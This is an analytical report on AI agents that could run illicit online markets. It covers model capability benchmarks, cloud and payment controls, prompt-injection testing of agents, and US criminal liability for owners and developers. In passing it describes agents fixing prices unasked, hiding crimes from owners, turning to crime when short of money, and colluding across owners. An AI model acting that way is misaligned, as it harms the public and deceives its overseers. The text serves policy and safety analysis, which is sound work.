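The Vending-Bench 2 figure is the most relevant to running a business, but it compares Chinese models with Western ones, not open-weight models with closed ones. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, and OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models.

Andon Labs also projected that Chinese models would catch up on this test in October 2027. The Western trend rises by $822 a month, so a lag of 111 days corresponds to a gap of about $3,000. The Chinese trend rises by $1,047 a month, so the gap shrinks by $225 a month and would close in about 13 months. This assumes that both trends stay linear for another year, and few trends in AI have done that.

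The lag of several months between closed and open-weight models gives police and companies some warning. If closed models became able to run a market reliably next spring, open-weight ones might follow by the end of that year. But the lag doesn't help with tasks that open-weight models can already do. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, ended its simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 with $8,164, about half of GPT-6 Astra's total but more than that of GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026. A model with those skills could probably answer customers and settle routine disputes, even if it would be a poor choice for the owner's larger decisions.

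Many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them, because the best ones need expensive hardware. Epoch AI, for example, tested several open-weight models through Fireworks and Together. Hosting companies could check identities, screen requests and ban customers just as a model's developer can, so using an open-weight model avoids these controls completely only when the owner also controls the hardware.

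### Cloud companies and identity rules

A market owner who wants to run a large open-weight model privately will probably rent a powerful computer. The cloud company that supplies it usually can't read what the model writes, and trying would alarm its lawful customers. The company knows who pays, which machines they rent and how much they use them. That is rarely enough to recognise a market, since a translation service might rent the same machine and use it as heavily. But it can be enough to find the market's owner once police have traced the market to that machine.

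Identity rules would make those records more reliable. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal also included a requirement to report the training of very large AI models, but an agent that settles disputes needs far less computing power, so only the identity checks would affect it.

Such a rule would work best against an agent with no owner, because the agent has no passport. It could hire someone who does, but that person could talk to the police. An owner would have less trouble if they had false papers or rented from a company in a country with no such rule. Lawful customers would face more paperwork, and journalists or dissidents who need to run a website anonymously would lose some protection.

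These rules may also become less useful over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, a market owner who is willing to wait a year will be able to run a comparable model at home without renting hardware, although the market's site will still need a server.

At the other extreme, some services bundle everything together. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents launched in September 2026, each come with a model, a cloud computer and a browser. An owner who ran a market on one would depend on OpenAI for all three, and OpenAI could stop the market with one decision.

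### Agent identifiers and payments

An agent identifier is a digital credential that an agent presents to the websites it deals with. It could show which provider's model the agent uses and include a code that the provider can match to the customer responsible. If an agent caused trouble, the website could report the code, and the provider could stop that agent without blocking other customers. With identifiers, workers on RentAHuman would at least have known when an offer came from an agent.

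A criminal's agent would not present an identifier. Identifiers help against such an agent only if businesses refuse to deal with agents that lack them, and an agent can avoid being refused by pretending to be a person. A bank or cloud company that already checks its customers' identities could enforce such a rule, but a forum where everyone is anonymous could not. Lawful users would also have reason to object if their agent used the same identifier everywhere, since websites could combine their records of it. A different identifier for each website would prevent that while still letting the provider trace complaints.

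Payment systems built for agents could offer tighter control. The owner would approve a budget, a list of sellers or individual purchases instead of giving the agent a card number. The payment company would reject everything else and have a record of who approved each payment. Dots already ask their users to confirm some risky actions. OpenAI says that, in the situations it tested, dots asked for confirmation even when the user had told them never to do so. In 100 simulated runs, dots received 16,600 malicious emails designed to make them divert payments or disclose private information, and none succeeded.

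Those safeguards protect an honest owner from thieves. The owner of a drug market would approve the purchase of a new server, so a confirmation step would create evidence against them but wouldn't stop the purchase. An agent with no owner would have nobody to approve its payments, so it couldn't use such a system and would have to rely on cryptocurrency.

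## Who would be responsible for a market run by an agent?

A court can't imprison an AI agent, and under current law it can't convict one either. If police find an agent running a drug market, prosecutors have to look for a person to charge. Their case depends on what that person did and knew.

### Why prosecutors need a person

Most crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal laws, has four levels of guilt. People act purposely if they want a result, knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing, recklessly if they consciously ignore a serious risk, and negligently if they should have noticed the risk but didn't. Drug trafficking generally requires knowledge or intent, not just recklessness or negligence.

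An agent can do things that would be crimes if a person did them knowingly. But *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) say they think lawyers could solve this problem. They argue that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to pursue a goal and avoid whatever would frustrate it, and that an agent might have one whether or not it is conscious. On this view, an agent that keeps finding new hosts for a drug market intends to keep the market open. For now, the law treats the agent as software and places any responsibility on the people who built or used it.

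A company, like an AI agent, has no mind of its own, but US courts can convict it by attributing to it what its employees did and knew. If a company's only worker is an AI agent, there may be no employee whose actions and knowledge a court could attribute to the company.

### One market, three possible defendants

Suppose an agent opens a darknet market on 1 January. Vendors sell $100,000 of drugs a month until police seize the server at the end of October. Sales total $1 million, and the agent collects a 5% commission, or $50,000. In March, a buyer dies after taking pills that contain fentanyl. The table compares three people who might have started the agent, assuming US law applies.

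| Person | Possible charges | What the prosecutor would have to prove | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who ordered the market | Drug distribution, conspiracy, money laundering | The owner gave the order and knew vendors would sell drugs | The agent's instructions, payments for servers |
| Owner who asked only for profit | The same, but only from when the owner knew | The owner learned of the drugs, or deliberately avoided learning, and kept supporting the market | Reports the owner opened, withdrawals, later instructions |
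| Developer who released the agent and left | Aiding drug distribution, or conspiracy | The developer meant to help people sell drugs | Advertisements, private messages, the agent's original goal |

An owner who told an agent to run the market would gain little by blaming it. Under federal law, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is as guilty as if they had done it. If pills sold on the market killed a buyer, prosecutors could also seek a longer sentence without showing that the owner wanted anyone to die.

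Silk Road is the closest precedent. In February 2015, a jury convicted Ross Ulbricht of seven charges, including distributing drugs and conspiring to launder money, and a judge later sentenced him to life in prison. Much of his site was automated, but Judge Katherine Forrest had ruled before the trial that this didn't preclude a conspiracy between Ulbricht and his users, because a person had designed the automation.

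An agent would complicate some charges. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and an agent is not legally a person, so prosecutors would have to rely on the owner's agreement with vendors or other people. Ulbricht was also convicted of running a "continuing criminal enterprise", which requires the defendant to have organised, supervised or managed at least five others. An owner with no staff could argue that the vendors don't count because they ran their own businesses. Replacing staff with an agent might therefore help an owner avoid one of the most serious charges, but the owner would still face prison on others.

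President Trump pardoned Ulbricht in January 2025. The pardon ended his punishment but didn't overturn the court rulings in his case, so prosecutors can still cite them. It also didn't protect later operators. The owners of Incognito and Empire still received their 30- and 40-year sentences in 2026.

The owner who asked only for profit is harder to convict. Forrest's reasoning fits poorly because this owner didn't design a drug market or ask for one. If the owner first reads about the drugs in a report on 30 April but keeps paying for the server and collecting the profits, prosecutors could probably charge the owner over the last six months of sales, worth $600,000, but not over the March death.

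An owner who refuses to read the reports can still be liable, because US courts treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it. But prosecutors have to prove that the owner suspected the crimes, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent might hide its crimes even from its owner. Prosecutors also couldn't offer the agent a shorter sentence for testifying, as they could with a human moderator.

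Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrongs. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that a founder who hires agents instead of staff and leaves them unsupervised would be difficult to hold liable in this way. One reason is that employers are normally vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, so a court would first have to decide that an agent can commit one.

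*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) mentions a small case of this kind. In 2014, a Swiss art group let a program spend up to $100 a week in bitcoin on random items from the darknet market Agora, and it bought ecstasy. Police seized the exhibits in January 2015. They later returned everything except the drugs, and prosecutors charged nobody. But the group had exhibited its purchases openly to provoke debate and wasn't making money from drug sales, so a market's owner could expect less sympathy.

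The developer who left has the strongest defence. Releasing an agent that can run any online business does not by itself amount to helping someone sell drugs, even if the developer knows that some people will misuse it. If the developer advertised the agent to drug dealers or gave it the goal of opening a drug market, leaving afterwards would not be a defence. The case is less clear if the developer's own tests showed that the agent turned to crime when it ran short of money. Releasing it anyway might be reckless, but recklessness usually isn't enough for a drug trafficking conviction.

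### What the Tornado Cash cases add

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. Its pools are smart contracts that nobody can change or switch off. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*).

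Six users sued over the sanctions, which were based on a law that lets the government block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the unchangeable contracts weren't property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The appeals judges rejected the lower court's comparison of the contracts to a vending machine, because a vending machine's owner can unplug it.

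The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025), but kept them on one of the developers, Roman Semenov, according to the industry group DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The government then argued that the lawsuit no longer served a purpose. The users objected and asked for a judgment, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. In April 2025, the trial judge barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions against the mixer.

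The Tornado Cash ruling would give an agent running a market only limited protection. Someone can seize the agent's server, change its instructions or take the keys to its wallet, so these are much easier to control than Tornado Cash's pools. Escrow might be an exception. If the market held payments in an unchangeable smart contract, the government might be unable to sanction the contract itself, though it could still sanction an owner or prosecute the people who used it. Levin and colleagues note that the court left open whether the government can sanction contracts that someone can change. It also left open whether Tornado Cash counts as an "entity", a question that could also arise about an agent with no owner.

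The ruling against the sanctions didn't protect the mixer's developers from prosecution. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions, so prosecutors could try him on those again. Later that month, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. Storm asked the judge to throw out the conviction.

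Storm's lawyers argued that he couldn't control the pools. Prosecutors emphasised that he and his partners had continued to maintain the website people used to reach the pools and had tried to profit from the service. An owner who collects commissions from an agent's market would have a weaker defence than Storm, while a developer who kept no control and took no money would have a stronger one.

A Dutch court was stricter in 2024, sentencing another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. It reasoned that the software did what its makers had designed it to do. Pertsev appealed. The court's reasoning applies less well to an agent, which can make choices its developer neither designed nor expected.

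Bitcoin Fog, a cryptocurrency mixer, is a simpler case because its operator controlled it. A US appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction in September 2026. The appeal was partly about whether the evidence reliably linked him to the mixer, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. If an owner were tried for ordering an agent to open a market, identity would probably also be the main issue.

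### Crimes that nobody planned

Campedelli separates crimes that people set up agents to commit from crimes that emerge when agents interact. An illicit market that an owner ordered an agent to run is the first kind. The second kind could arise if three owners each told an agent to make money, and one agent sold stolen data, another held the payments and a third judged disputes. Together, the agents would be running a criminal marketplace that none of the owners asked for.

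A prosecutor would have to show what each owner knew, and each owner could truthfully say that their own agent did only part of the work. The vending-machine agents suggest how such an arrangement could begin, since Andon Labs told them to make money and they fixed prices without being told to.

Campedelli also distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect of an agent, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks any binding rule, and criminal behaviour, which breaks criminal law. For an agent, ignoring its owner's spending limit is deviant, breaking a hosting contract is also unlawful, and selling stolen card numbers is criminal. Responding early to deviant behaviour could prevent some crimes and would give investigators evidence that the owner had received a warning.

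### Proposals to close the gaps

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on agents and to require developers to build agents that refuse to commit serious crimes even when their owners order them to. They call these agents "law-following AIs" and contrast them with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and break the law whenever they expect their owners to benefit.

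An agent could have duties without having rights. The argument is that AI systems can already read laws and reason about them, so people can reasonably demand that they obey. If a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, the law might well require it to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) stresses in its review of this proposal that today's rules also assume human helpers answer for their own crimes. Silk Road's moderators had a reason to refuse the job because they could go to prison for what they did, but an agent that replaces them has no such reason unless someone builds it in.

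O'Keefe and colleagues suggest fining people who develop, possess or use AI henchmen, and keeping such agents off large computing systems. They also suggest that anyone who wants to use an agent in the riskiest settings, above all government, should first have to show that it follows the law, but they aren't sure whether to require this elsewhere.

The proposal would help most when the owner asked only for profit, because a law-following agent would choose a lawful business. It would do little to stop an owner who wants a drug market and can remove an open-weight model's refusals. A ban on possessing an AI henchman would at least give prosecutors another charge, but lawmakers would have to define the term without outlawing the models that safety researchers study. Obeying existing law may not be enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some actions are harmless when people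 do them but harmful at an AI's speed or scale. Even supporters such as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) are cautious, calling law-following systems "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

Another approach is to make developers pay for the harm their agents do. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties, so victims wouldn't have to prove the developer was careless. It would apply when the model's conduct would be a crime, an intentional wrong or negligence if an adult human did the same thing. Victims can already try suing under ordinary product liability law. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the developers of a chatbot.

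Strict liability would give developers a strong reason to test agents before release. But it could make them pay for crimes they couldn't have prevented, especially if someone else had removed a model's safeguards. Small developers might stop releasing open-weight models. Anonymous developers would face less risk, because victims wouldn't know whom to sue.

Registration would link each agent to a person responsible for it. Drug dealers wouldn't register, but prosecutors could charge them with running an unregistered agent, which might be easier to prove than that they knew about the drugs. Lawmakers could limit the burden on lawful users by requiring registration only for agents that hold other people's money or rent their own servers. Even then, registration would create a large database of who runs which agents, and nobody would be responsible for an agent whose registered owner had died.

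### When there is no owner

*Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests giving agents a limited legal identity, somewhat like a company's, so that victims could sue them and courts could fine them or make them carry insurance. But owners could use the agent to avoid liability themselves. If the agent in the example sent $45,000 of its commissions to its owner and kept $5,000, a victim who could sue only the agent would get at most $5,000. The paper therefore recommends that people who help to launch an agent or profit from it remain liable as well.

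If the market has no owner, the government can still try to seize its money. Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted person's sentence, but civil forfeiture is a case against the property and doesn't require a conviction. In the United States, the government generally has to show that the property was more likely than not connected to a crime. Civil forfeiture allowed prosecutors to pursue Alexandre Cazes's assets after he died in custody. An agent couldn't contest the case in its own name. Buyers could claim their deposits, but they would have to tell the court what they had been trying to buy.

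Forfeiture takes away the proceeds of a crime, which is a much weaker deterrent than punishment. Let g be the profit from a market and p the chance of losing it. If losing the profit is the only consequence, the market is still worth

(1 − p)·g

on average, which is positive unless forfeiture is certain. To make the market a bad bet, the offender also has to face a further loss, L, large enough that

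p·L > (1 − p)·g.

If a crime would bring a profit of $50,000 and carries a 10% chance of getting caught, the loss from being caught must exceed $450,000 to deter it. Decades in prison would be a greater loss than that to almost anyone, but an agent with no owner can lose only what is in its wallet. Requiring agents to post a bond would give them more to lose, but an agent running a drug market would be unlikely to comply.

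Even this calculation assumes that the agent weighs possible losses. An agent following an old instruction to keep the market open might carry on whatever the penalty, though seizing or freezing its money could still stop it. The threat of prison would still deter some vendors, suppliers and people thinking of releasing such an agent, but only if they believed police could find them.
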